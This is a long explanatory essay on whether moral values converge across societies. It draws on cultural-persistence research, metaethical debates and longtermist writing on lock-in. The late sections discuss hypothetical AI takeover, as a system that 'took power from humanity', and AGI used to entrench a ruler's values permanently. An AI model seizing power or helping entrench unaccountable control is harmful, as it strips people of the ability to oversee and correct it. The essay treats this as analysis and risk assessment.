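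Once Britain had decided to end slavery, it pressed other countries to do the same. In 1850, for example, British warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the import of slaves that year. So although nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, these abolitions can't count as nearly two hundred separate tests of whether societies tend to reject it.

### How long do old differences last?

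Slavery may also have created differences between peoples that lasted after it ended. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) estimates how many people slave traders took from each African ethnic group and compares these figures with a 2005 survey. Members of the groups that had lost the most people trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that distrust became useful when people they knew might kidnap someone or trick them into slavery, and that parents then passed this distrust on to their children.

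Many economists have looked for long persistence of this kind. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly argues that much of their evidence is weaker than it seems, because neighbouring places resemble each other for many reasons.

Suppose a hundred villages are spread evenly over five valleys, and villages in the same valley always share the same customs. For each valley, one coin toss decided whether it was raided in the past, and another decided whether its people are distrustful today. The chance that the raided valleys are exactly the distrustful ones is 1 in 32. A researcher who treated the villages as independent would calculate that chance as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and conclude that raiding must have caused distrust.

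Kelly tested 27 published studies by replacing the historical cause with *spatial noise*, random numbers arranged so that nearby places have similar values. In most of the studies, the noise often predicted the modern outcome better than the supposed cause did.

The past may still have had an effect. Researchers can allow for the resemblance between neighbours when they calculate their margins of error, and some findings may survive. They can also look for comparisons that geography doesn't explain so easily, and Nunn and Wantchekon had made two. First, they found that Africans whose ancestors lived further from the coast, and so from the slave ships, are more trusting today, but found no such pattern in Asia, where there was no such trade. Second, they compared people who live in the same kind of place but whose ancestors came from different groups, and still found less trust among those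 whose ancestors had suffered more raids. These checks make coincidence less likely, although distance from the coast could also have affected trust through colonial rule or other trade.

Kelly's criticism also bears on Talhelm's evidence. China's rice regions are mostly in the south and its wheat regions in the north, so any other difference between north and south could produce the same pattern. We still need to explain why the relationship has grown stronger, but the explanation may not be farming.

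Even a real effect may be disappearing. If a difference in trust halved with each generation, only 1/64 of it would remain after six generations, or about 150 years, though a large enough survey might still detect that remainder.

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Paola Giuliano and Nunn investigated why some traditions last longer than others. A tradition is useful if it contains what earlier generations learned about conditions that still hold. A farmer whose climate is much like her grandmother's can save trouble by planting when her grandmother did. If the climate has changed, she may do better to work out the planting time for herself.

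Giuliano and Nunn used temperature records going back to the year 500 to measure how much the climate varied from one generation to the next. People whose ancestors lived with more variation now consider tradition less important. Their customs, including those about women's work and cousin marriage, have also persisted less. Among Indigenous peoples in North America, those from less stable climates are less likely to speak their traditional language.

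The theory predicts that rapid change will eventually weaken inherited customs, but people who abandon different traditions need not adopt the same new one. *Cultural Evolution*, a related theoretical work, also assumes that migration and social change can leave people with customs that no longer suit their circumstances. It allows that parents may pass on modified customs, people may copy other societies, or groups with more useful customs may grow faster. Copying is likely to make societies more alike, but adapting to different circumstances could keep them different.

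### Four explanations of convergence

Where societies have come to agree, the cause could be better reasoning, similar economic conditions, contact and imitation, or conquest and other pressure. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same case, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if conditions changed.

| Explanation | What should happen if conditions change |
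|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Agreement survives changes in wealth and power, and isolated societies reach it too |
| Similar economic conditions | Values change again when the way people make a living does |
| Contact and imitation | Values follow whichever societies people now admire or learn from, and drift apart if contact ends |
| Conquest or pressure | Old values return when the pressure ends, unless people have come to believe in the new ones |

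Reasoning probably helped turn people against slavery. Abolitionists publicised conditions on slave ships, and many people changed their minds when they learned the facts. But Forethought points out that progress has come most readily for groups that could protest. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who think these animals matter can take this as evidence that reasoning achieves much less when the victims can't strike or vote, but people who think the animals matter little will see no failure to explain.

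The main evidence that economic conditions shape values is that countries with similar incomes have had similar values throughout the forty years of the survey. White and Muthukrishna's result about individual incomes doesn't refute this, because being richer than one's neighbours is different from living in a rich country. A poor Swede still has Swedish schools, courts and pensions. But the growing gap in values between Canada and Hong Kong and the continued strength of religion in the rich Persian Gulf states show that income is far from the whole explanation. Forethought adds that if liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies succeed, the trend might not outlast a change such as advanced AI removing the economic value of human labour.

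Contact and imitation would explain why educated people have moved towards Western values, and perhaps why neighbouring countries have become more alike. On this account, modern values depend a good deal on which countries became rich and powerful first. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Convergence could then be path-dependent even if it eventually became worldwide, because a different history would have led everyone to agree on different values.

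People who change their behavior under pressure can later change their beliefs too. The Mormon Church regarded polygamy as a religious duty until the US government tried to suppress it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Removing the original pressure would probably not bring polygamy back. Forethought also cites Germany and Japan, which adopted democratic values after 1945 and kept them after the military occupation ended.

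An explanation of how people came to agree may therefore not explain why they still do. Britain no longer has the naval power it used against the slave trade, yet countries that abolished slavery under British pressure have not gone back to it. Something else must now sustain their laws, be it conviction, economic interest or the disapproval of other countries. To find out which, we would need to see what happened when one of these was missing. Germany in the Second World War is a partial test. It had the economic demand for forced labour and cared little about foreign disapproval, and it forced millions of people to work.

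## What would agreement about values show?

Suppose every society came to condemn forced labour without any pressure from its neighbours. Someone might take this agreement as evidence that forced labour is wrong, which we can call the *evidential* claim about agreement. The *constitutive* claim is that forced labour is wrong because people who considered it properly would all condemn it.

A jury's verdict shows the difference between agreement that is evidence of a fact and agreement that creates one. If twelve jurors agree that a man robbed a bank, their agreement is evidence that he did, but they could all be mistaken. Their agreement also makes him a convicted robber, and they can't be mistaken about that, because the verdict itself convicts him.

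The two claims also differ over what disagreement would show. If the jurors can't agree, the man still either robbed the bank or didn't, but there is no conviction. Similarly, if people would always disagree about forced labour, supporters of the evidential claim could say that the truth is hard to find, while on the constitutive claim there might be no truth about it.

### Truth as the end of inquiry

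The American philosopher Charles Peirce offered the standard model for the constitutive claim in 1878, when he described truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, explains this through Peirce's comparison with π. Someone calculating π can add decimal places forever, getting steadily closer to its value without ever finishing. Inquirers could likewise keep getting closer to the truth about a question without ever completing their inquiry.

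For Peirce, it matters how people reach agreement. They can settle their opinions by ignoring contrary evidence, obeying an institution, or picking whichever beliefs seem most elegant. A government might produce complete agreement by burning every dissenting book, but later investigators could overturn that agreement. Peirce thought that only the method of science, in which a community tries to make its beliefs fit something independent of those beliefs, would lead everyone to the same conclusion.

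Bertrand Russell objected that the last man on earth will probably be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions. Legg replies that the "end" of inquiry is its goal, not its final day. According to Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, Peirce later described truth as what people *would* believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry. That version doesn't require anyone to reach the truth, or even to survive long enough to look for it.

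W. V. Quine raised the problem that it is unclear what makes one theory nearer to the truth than another, in the way that one number can be nearer to π than another. Legg answers that scientists can compare theories by whether they successfully predict something new. The problem is more serious for values, because moral theories have no obvious equivalent of this test. A moral theory might correctly predict what people will think about a new trolley case, but that would show that it describes their opinions well, and people who reject those opinions could still accept the prediction.

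Peirce is also an imperfect example of the constitutive claim. Legg thinks Peirce was explaining that when we call something true, we expect further inquiry not to overturn it. Peirce also believed in real things that are independent of our opinions. Someone who applies his account to values has to decide whether inquirers would agree because they were responding to independent moral facts, or whether moral truth consists only in their agreement.

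### Smith, Parfit and Williams

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something if she would want herself to do it were she fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly. His account resembles the ideal-adviser theories described earlier, but Smith also requires that all fully rational people want the same thing done in the same circumstances.

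Suppose a woman finds a wallet in the street. On Smith's account, she has a reason to return it if every fully rational person would want someone in her position to do so. If some would want this and others wouldn't, she has no such reason, even if her own fully rational self would want her to return it. On a theory that made reasons relative to each person, she would still have a reason. Smith's account therefore carries a large risk, because if fully rational people wouldn't converge on anything, there would be no moral reasons at all.

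Smith gives three grounds for optimism that fully rational people would converge on the same values. People already agree about a great deal, moral argument has ended some disagreements that once looked permanent, and we can often explain the disagreements that remain in a way that makes them less worrying. For example, one side may have taken its views from a religious authority without thinking them through. If fully rational people did converge, Smith thinks the best explanation would be that they had discovered moral truths by reasoning.

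*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* challenges the appeal to history on the grounds that people may come to agree for reasons unrelated to the merits of the arguments. Smith therefore also needs evidence that they changed their minds for the right reasons. The objection seems correct. Brazil banned the import of slaves while British warships were in its harbours, so the ban is little evidence of what fully rational Brazilians would have wanted.

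Derek Parfit made a similar prediction in *On What Matters* (2011) but gave agreement a different role. He thought people would have similar views about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. As a realist, he didn't think their agreement would make those views true. But he accepted that deep disagreement under those conditions would make it hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths.

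Parfit tried to show that some famous disagreements are smaller than they look. He argued that the best versions of three theories support the same principles: Kantian ethics, consequentialism, and the view that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Their defenders, he said, are climbing the same mountain on different sides. This agreement is weaker evidence than if three groups had reached the same conclusions separately, because Parfit revised the theories before comparing them.

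Bernard Williams thought that even complete agreement about values might show very little. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he contrasts ethics with science, where we can hope to explain agreement by saying that inquirers have found out how things are. Astronomers in Chile and Japan agree about the distance to the moon because both have measured it. People in both countries might also agree that murder is wrong, but the reason may be that no community can last long if its members kill one another freely. That would explain their agreement even if they had not detected any fact about wrongness.

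Williams allowed for a more local kind of ethical knowledge. People who share a concept such as cruelty or treachery, which both describes and condemns an act, can reliably agree about when it applies. But their agreement doesn't show that people who lack the concept, or who have given it up, are making a mistake.

### How strong is the evidence?

A numerical example illustrates Williams's point about explanation. Suppose people would agree about some moral question with probability 0.6 if their judgments track moral truth, meaning that they respond to it reliably, and with probability 0.05 if they don't. Discovering that people agree then multiplies the odds that their judgments track the truth by 0.6/0.05, or 12. But if a shared cause, such as a common upbringing, would produce agreement with probability 0.5 even if their judgments didn't track the truth, agreement multiplies those odds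 by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

The table applies these figures to someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the judgments track the truth.

| | Effect of agreement on the odds | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | Multiplied by 12 | 75% | 10% |
| Shared cause | Multiplied by 1.2 | 23% | 17% |

A shared cause might also make agreement more likely among people whose judgments do track the truth. If it raised the 0.6 to 0.8, agreement would multiply the odds by 1.6, which is still weak evidence. Someone who gave a shared cause an even chance would average 0.05 and 0.5 to get 0.275. With the original 0.6, agreement would then multiply the odds by about 2.2. So learning why people agree can matter more than learning how many agree.

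The calculation treats a world without moral truths the same as one where moral truths exist but nobody can detect them, because people's judgments fail to track moral truth in both. Agreement is therefore equally strong evidence against each possibility, and a shared cause of the agreement weakens that evidence equally.

### The spread of liberal values

Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) is the best-known recent attempt to use agreement as evidence. He points to a trend towards liberalism over centuries and on many subjects. Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing needless violence and coercion. Slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half now are. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people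 a year in 1300 to about 3. Most countries have also abolished judicial torture and given women the vote.

Huemer argues that separate explanations for each change would require a huge coincidence. Even if slavery ended because it became unprofitable in industrial economies, that would not explain why people stopped seeing war as glorious and women gained the vote in the same period. He thinks biological evolution can't explain the changes either, since attitudes to racial segregation in America changed within a few decades, much too quickly for genes to spread.

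He proposes instead that some people in every period are slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice a few of their society's errors, though they rarely see far beyond the customs they grew up with. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and a later generation that accepted his argument could extend it to atheists. Such reformers also tend to be writers, professors and leaders, so they have more influence than most people, and their small corrections add up over centuries.

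In Huemer's account, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they widely consider unjust. If slavery is unjust, people were therefore likely to abolish it eventually. Huemer doesn't claim that the injustice of slavery physically caused parliaments to vote against it. He thinks the lack of a causal connection is no special problem for ethics, because numbers don't cause anything either and we still know arithmetic.

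Huemer thinks the trend would be very unlikely if moral beliefs didn't track the truth. His critics think some other common cause made it fairly likely. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, argues that rising wealth explains the changes better than gradual moral learning does. A common cause like wealth could change attitudes to war, slavery and women's rights together without any coincidence.

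Huemer had already replied that wealth doesn't seem to make people liberal, since aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else. The post answers this well, using the earlier distinction between being rich and living in a rich country. Rich people save more than their neighbours, for instance, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. The post also objects that the historical record shows change but not convergence, since opinions may vary as much today as they did thousands of years ago. The surveys in the previous section support part of this objection, because they show that values in many countries have moved further apart since the 1980s.

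Hopster (2019) also argues, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, that anti-realists can explain the historical evidence better than Huemer can. People who reject Huemer's explanation can still hold that abolition was progress. *Moral Teleology* defends the possibility of moral progress, explains its modern forms through cultural evolution, and argues that moral realism can't account for it.

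Huemer's account of reformers has another weakness. If writers and professors have unusual influence, any values that appeal to them will tend to spread, whether or not those values are true. To support his explanation, he would need evidence that less biased people tend to become more liberal, based on a measure of bias that doesn't already count illiberal opinions as biased. For example, researchers could test how well people notice faults in arguments for non-moral conclusions they like, then see whether those who do best become more liberal in societies with very different traditions.

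### Evolution and shared starting points

Some agreement is so widespread that a common upbringing can't explain it. Nearly everyone thinks they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection explains this agreement. Ancestors who were inclined to feed their children and help those who helped them left more descendants. Selection mostly shaped these basic inclinations rather than people's considered judgments, but if the inclinations had been very different, the judgments would have been too. If humans had evolved to be more like ants, they might see their own survival as valuable only when it was useful to the colony.

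Natural selection would probably lead people to agree about caring for one's children whether or not this judgment is independently true, so their agreement is almost no evidence that it is. If the probability of agreement was 0.95 given that the judgment tracks the truth, and 0.9 given only natural selection, then agreement multiplies the odds that the judgment tracks the truth by less than 1.06.

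Street goes further and argues that realists face a dilemma. If they say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, then it pushed our values in arbitrary directions, and we would need extraordinary luck to have ended up with mostly true beliefs. They could say instead that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to survive, but Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who believed they should care for their children had more surviving children because the belief led them to do so, and adding that the belief was true explains nothing more. Her account also explains why people tend to favour their own group, a tendency that many of them reject on reflection.

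A realist might hope that reflection could correct values that natural selection had distorted. Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed people's values, but argues that people can test a value only against their other values and the non-moral facts. If selection had distorted nearly all the values they began with, they would be judging mistaken values by other mistaken values.

Philosophers have replied to both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truth are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists have an acceptable answer whether a particular normative claim is true or false. If pain is bad, for instance, evolution would have led us to a true belief by making us avoid injury, even though it didn't select us for detecting truths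 about value.

Street herself had discussed pain. If pain is a sensation that someone could enjoy, it isn't obvious that a patient who comes to enjoy it after taking a drug has any reason to stop it. If pain is by definition something we're inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on our attitudes, as anti-realists say. Realists can reply that we may rely on what seems obvious about pain until we have a reason to doubt it. Street would answer that the evolutionary origin of those beliefs is such a reason. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that a newer kind of realism, associated with T. M. Scanlon, doesn't need evolution to have tracked the truth but faces another version of Street's dilemma.

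Huemer accepts much of what Street says about inherited values, and even welcomes it, because it gives us a reason to distrust traditional hostility to outsiders and enthusiasm for conquest. Liberal values seem to go against these inclinations, so he thinks they are more likely to come from reason. But people could also become more liberal by extending inherited sympathy to strangers once they learn how similar strangers are to themselves. Descendants of ant-like creatures might reflect just as carefully and extend quite different feelings. Agreement among humans may show only that they began from similar places, so the endpoint could still depend heavily on the starting point.

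Street instead understands moral truth in terms of what people would value in reflective equilibrium. In her example of such a theory, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has that reason would survive scrutiny in light of her other values. This is a constitutive claim without Smith's requirement that everyone agree. People with similar inherited values would often have similar reasons, and the theory can explain this without appealing to coincidence.

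### What would persistent disagreement show?

Realists can accept a good deal of disagreement. Huemer points out that the ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had incompatible accounts of how the world began, and that this is no evidence against geology. We should expect people to start with many false beliefs and, if they have some way of correcting their errors, to converge slowly. Money, religion, loyalty and ignorance can all delay convergence.

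But a realist who defends her view by saying she expected disagreement can't also treat agreement as powerful confirmation. Suppose she expects so much error that she gives agreement only a 0.1 chance even if moral judgments track the truth, against 0.05 if they don't. Disagreement would then hardly affect her view, because it would multiply the odds that moral judgments track the truth by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. But agreement would only double those odds.

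Blaming disagreement on bias is most convincing when there is evidence of the bias apart from the disputed opinion. A planter who owned two hundred slaves had a financial reason to defend slavery that even someone with no opinion about it could see. If a realist calls an influence distorting because it leads people to reject her view, she has no independent reason to think they are the ones who are wrong. Parfit's prediction would be true by definition if "distorting influences" meant whatever keeps people from agreeing.

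Anti-realists can expect agreement too. People have similar bodies and emotions, and they depend on one another in similar ways, so many may end up with similar values without detecting anything independent of themselves. Anti-realists would have more to explain if creatures with very different bodies, emotions and histories reflected separately and reached the same detailed moral views. Even then, the creatures might agree because they had needed similar rules to cooperate.

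Disagreement between people who had reflected well would be better evidence than ordinary disagreement, but we have hardly any direct evidence about such people. The simulations described earlier show that making views consistent and systematic often isn't enough to produce agreement. This counts against Smith's hope if being fully rational requires little more than consistency and true beliefs about the non-moral facts. He could answer that full rationality also includes an ability to recognise moral reasons, but then he would need some other argument that such reasons exist.

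### Convergence without correctness, and correctness without convergence

Agreement and moral truth can combine in more ways than the debate between realists and anti-realists suggests. Wei Dai lists six in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, without committing to any.

| What there are facts about | What would happen to intelligent beings' values |
|---|---|
| What everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover and adopt it | Most would come to share similar values |
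| What everyone should value, but this motivates only part of each mind | Most would share moral values while keeping some of their own |
| How to turn emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences | They could correctly reach different values |
| Neither of these, but each person's reflection has a single endpoint | Each person could call that endpoint her real values |
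| Neither of these, and reflection is unstable | The result might depend on the order of arguments, or a cup of coffee beforehand |
| Nothing normative, not even what is rational | Nothing would settle which values or ways of deciding were correct |

A commenter on the post notes that intelligent beings might share preferences because of evolution, even if there are no facts about what they should prefer. Another suggests that humans might agree with one another even if intelligent beings in general would not. Agreement among all humans therefore wouldn't establish the first possibility. If humans kept disagreeing, they might still be at an early stage of discovering moral facts, or those facts might have too little influence over what they want.

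On the third possibility, neither agreement nor disagreement about values would show whether anyone had made a mistake. Suppose one woman is moved mainly by sympathy and another by admiration for great achievements. Both might turn their feelings into preferences correctly and still end up with different values.

Suppose the sympathetic woman adopts a method of reflection that always leaves her indifferent to other people's suffering, whichever arguments she considers first. Everyone who used the method might agree with her. But according to a comment under Dai's post, there are right and wrong ways to reflect if the third possibility is true, so even a person whose reflection converges may have reflected wrongly. If the correct method would have preserved her sympathy, she and everyone who agreed with her would have values that are wrong for them.

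## Will the long-run future of values depend on what happens now?

A society with mistaken values may correct them later. If later generations always did so, today's choices would make no difference to values in the distant future. A common objection to trying to improve the long-run future is that, unless people go extinct, the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade.

Suppose a reform makes it 10 percentage points more likely that a society is well governed a century later, and half of the remaining difference disappears in each century after that. The differences are 10 points, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 20, however long civilisation lasts. If the difference instead stayed at 10 points for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the total would be 100,000. A 1-in-1,000 chance of such a lasting effect would add 100 to the expected total, five times as much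 as the fading effect. So for someone who cares about the very long run, a small chance of a lasting effect can matter more than a certain effect that fades.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says that a reply to the objection must identify effects that meet three conditions:

- They are path-dependent, by which he means that they could easily not have occurred.
- They are extremely persistent, lasting on average for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence.
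- They predictably change the future's *expected value*, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

People who raise the objection often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those figures, there is only about a 25% chance that human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. In the other cases, preventing extinction mostly affects who lives here, and its value depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements.

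MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. A system that took power from humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run is comparing the quality of two civilisations in the far future. He sees no strong reason why we could make that comparison but not compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A critic could answer that two human futures are much more alike than a human future and an AI one. He replies that human futures may also differ enormously in value, a claim that depends on an argument considered below.

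### What counts as lock-in?

Most writers on this subject use the term "lock-in". In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. Suppose five constitutions each have a 20% chance of governing the world in a million years. A treaty that raises one constitution's chance to 96% and lowers the others to 1% each locks in that constitution, even if future citizens are free to change it. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a feature can be locked in without anybody in the society knowing.

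They reject Toby Ord's definition, under which the key features of a locked-in civilisation are almost impossible to change, because it doesn't specify who would have to be unable to change them. Beings designed to dislike a change might be able to make it but never do so. *What is lock-in* lists narrower definitions, including an earlier one by Riedel that applies only when a single AI-run authority with unchanging values makes the world's most important decisions.

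MacAskill thinks the 2023 definition is the best available, but he prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* because "lock-in" suggests an inescapable condition. That would leave out a ruler who could change his mind but never will. Defining lock-in as a condition that persists would leave out a society that keeps changing along a course set by some early event. Since there is no exact point at which uncertainty becomes "notable", lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

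Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 definition also treats very different cases alike. It doesn't distinguish a society that fixed its values in a panic from one that is unlikely to change its values because it has considered the alternatives for a thousand years and remains willing to listen.

### How values could persist

Societies could stop changing, although almost everything about past ones has changed and we might expect that to continue. MacAskill illustrates this possibility by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always settles. To show that change may stop soon, and not just that it can stop, he has to explain what would remove its causes.

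MacAskill considers two groups of causes. The first is that people who want to control the future eventually die, can't choose their successors' values and can't set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. The second is that inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. He thinks *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could remove most of these obstacles. Finnveden and colleagues use the term for AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

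Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, put the AGI in charge of the police and army, and store copies of the AGI in many places. Whenever officials doubted that the working systems still had their original goals, they could start up an original copy and consult it. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could question the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

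Preserving the stored copies is the easiest part. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the government would have to keep them in different places.

It is harder to keep an AGI's values the same as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values in a mixture of habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If AGI were similar, an institution could consult fresh copies about each new dilemma, explain the facts to them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. Gloor proposed the same method to test whether a person's reflection is order-dependent, but here its purpose would be to keep values fixed. A majority vote would remove random changes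 but not a change that every copy made for the same reason. If an argument persuaded all the copies to abandon the constitution, the institution could accept their decision or forbid AGI systems to consider such arguments.

That choice limits what the authors claim. They accept that institutions willing to follow philosophy wherever it leads might all end up behaving similarly, perhaps because moral realism is true. In that case, many different sets of values could survive only in institutions that refused to pursue certain questions.

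They also claim only that extreme stability would be feasible, not that anyone would choose it. They are confident that a civilisation willing to stagnate could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think it more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AGI a chosen set of values. *Weak point in “most important century”* counts lock-in among the weakest points of its author's earlier series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and calls the series' main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

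*Very long lives* would remove another source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the army, police and Politburo with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. They also cite Bryan Caplan's view that the need to replace dead leaders was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if most dictators fall to rivals, while the few secure regimes change mainly through succession. Immortality would then matter most in combination with the other mechanisms.

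Rulers could also pass on their values by *designing their successors*. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens he had designed to approve of him. Democracies might do something similar with good intentions. If moral progress happens partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, parents who ensure that their children share their morals could end it.

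*Self-modification* would let people do the same to their own future selves. A believer might make her faith immune to evidence, or give herself both a wish to obey her teacher and a wish never to lose that wish. A preference protected in this way works like an absorbing state. Even if people left themselves free to change, their final values might depend heavily on their first few alterations, since each would affect which ones they wanted next.

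*Concentrated power* would reduce disruption from outside. A world dictator would have no rivals and no need to listen to anyone who disagreed with him, though he might still reflect carefully or give up power. A balance of power could also last if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. New inventions might upset these arrangements until there was almost nothing left to discover.

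### From ten years to ten million

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether the leaders keep power depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in every period, they will eventually lose power. But they have a 12% chance of lasting through 20 periods, which add up to more than 10 million years because the periods get longer. If they also halve the risk each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

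MacAskill supports his view that people would attempt this with examples of rulers who tried to destroy rival beliefs. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars in 1209 killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But such efforts could also fail quickly. In another of his examples, Mary I burned Protestants in England, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values, but whether they will succeed depends on the new technology.

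Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect lock-in at some point. If each century brings even a 1% chance of entering a permanent state, the chance of having entered one after 10,000 years is 63%. This argument gives no reason to expect lock-in this century, so MacAskill's case for acting now depends on AGI arriving soon and accelerating other discoveries.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking over. *Variance* measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500. Events that moved the chance of the better outcome to either 79% or 21% would reduce it by about a third, so a good deal would still be undecided. The estimate is his judgment, because there is no sample of civilisations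 from which to calculate it.

His third condition is the hardest to meet. An event can narrow the range of possible futures without making them better or worse on average. For instance, people who lived for a million years might cling to the prejudices of their youth, or they might learn from mistakes that each new generation would otherwise repeat. The case is stronger for dictatorship, because MacAskill thinks the people who tend to seize power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic.

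### Would most people come to hold the right values?

Lasting values would be less worrying if people reached the right ones before fixing them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about, if nothing such as an early dictatorship prevented them. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or *WAM-convergence*. MacAskill writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that a surprising number of people expect so much convergence that they think even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of creating a near-best future.

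The motivation has to be a desire to do good *de dicto*, meaning whatever the good turns out to be. Suppose Alice devotes her life to fighting poverty because she thinks this does the most good. She has this desire if she would switch to something else on learning that it did more good. If she would keep fighting poverty anyway, she wants only the particular thing that she now believes is good.

People today agree about many goods, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that values will converge, because health, money and freedom help people achieve almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a malaria vaccine. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the world with uniformly blissful beings who want almost nothing, and the second might see little value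 in them.

Another reason for caution is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a *random walk*, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction.

The table shows when this would lead to large disagreements. Two people start with the same opinion, represented as a point on a line. At each step, each opinion moves one unit left or right at random. In the last column, each opinion first moves a tenth of the way back towards a point that is the same for both people. The gaps are root-mean-square averages.

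| Steps of reflection | Typical gap with no common pull | Typical gap with a common pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3.2 |

After ten steps the two cases look much the same, so Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that present agreement is weak evidence of lasting agreement, though it is equally weak evidence against it. The random-walk model predicts great divergence only if nothing pulls people's opinions together, and whether anything does is the point in dispute.

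### Realism and anti-realism

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that WAM-convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people could converge on them, but the facts may be very different from what anyone now wants. Some philosophers think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people might avoid learning moral truths that would lead them to give up things they love, much as some people avoid lectures about charity. If instead people can believe an act is wrong without caring, everyone might accept the moral truth and ignore it.

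This is a good reason to doubt that agreement would automatically lead to action, but a weaker reason to think that people would never act on an unfamiliar morality. Equality between men and women would have seemed bizarre in many past societies, but their descendants came to accept it through many smaller changes. The argument is therefore stronger if people must make their most important decisions soon.

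If there are no objective moral facts, what counts as accurate depends on the person. On the simplest view, the better outcome is the one a person prefers now, and no future could match everyone's current preferences. On a more sophisticated view, the better outcome is the one that person would prefer after an idealisation procedure. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who doubt there is a correct morality have little reason to believe in a correct procedure, so different people may use different procedures.

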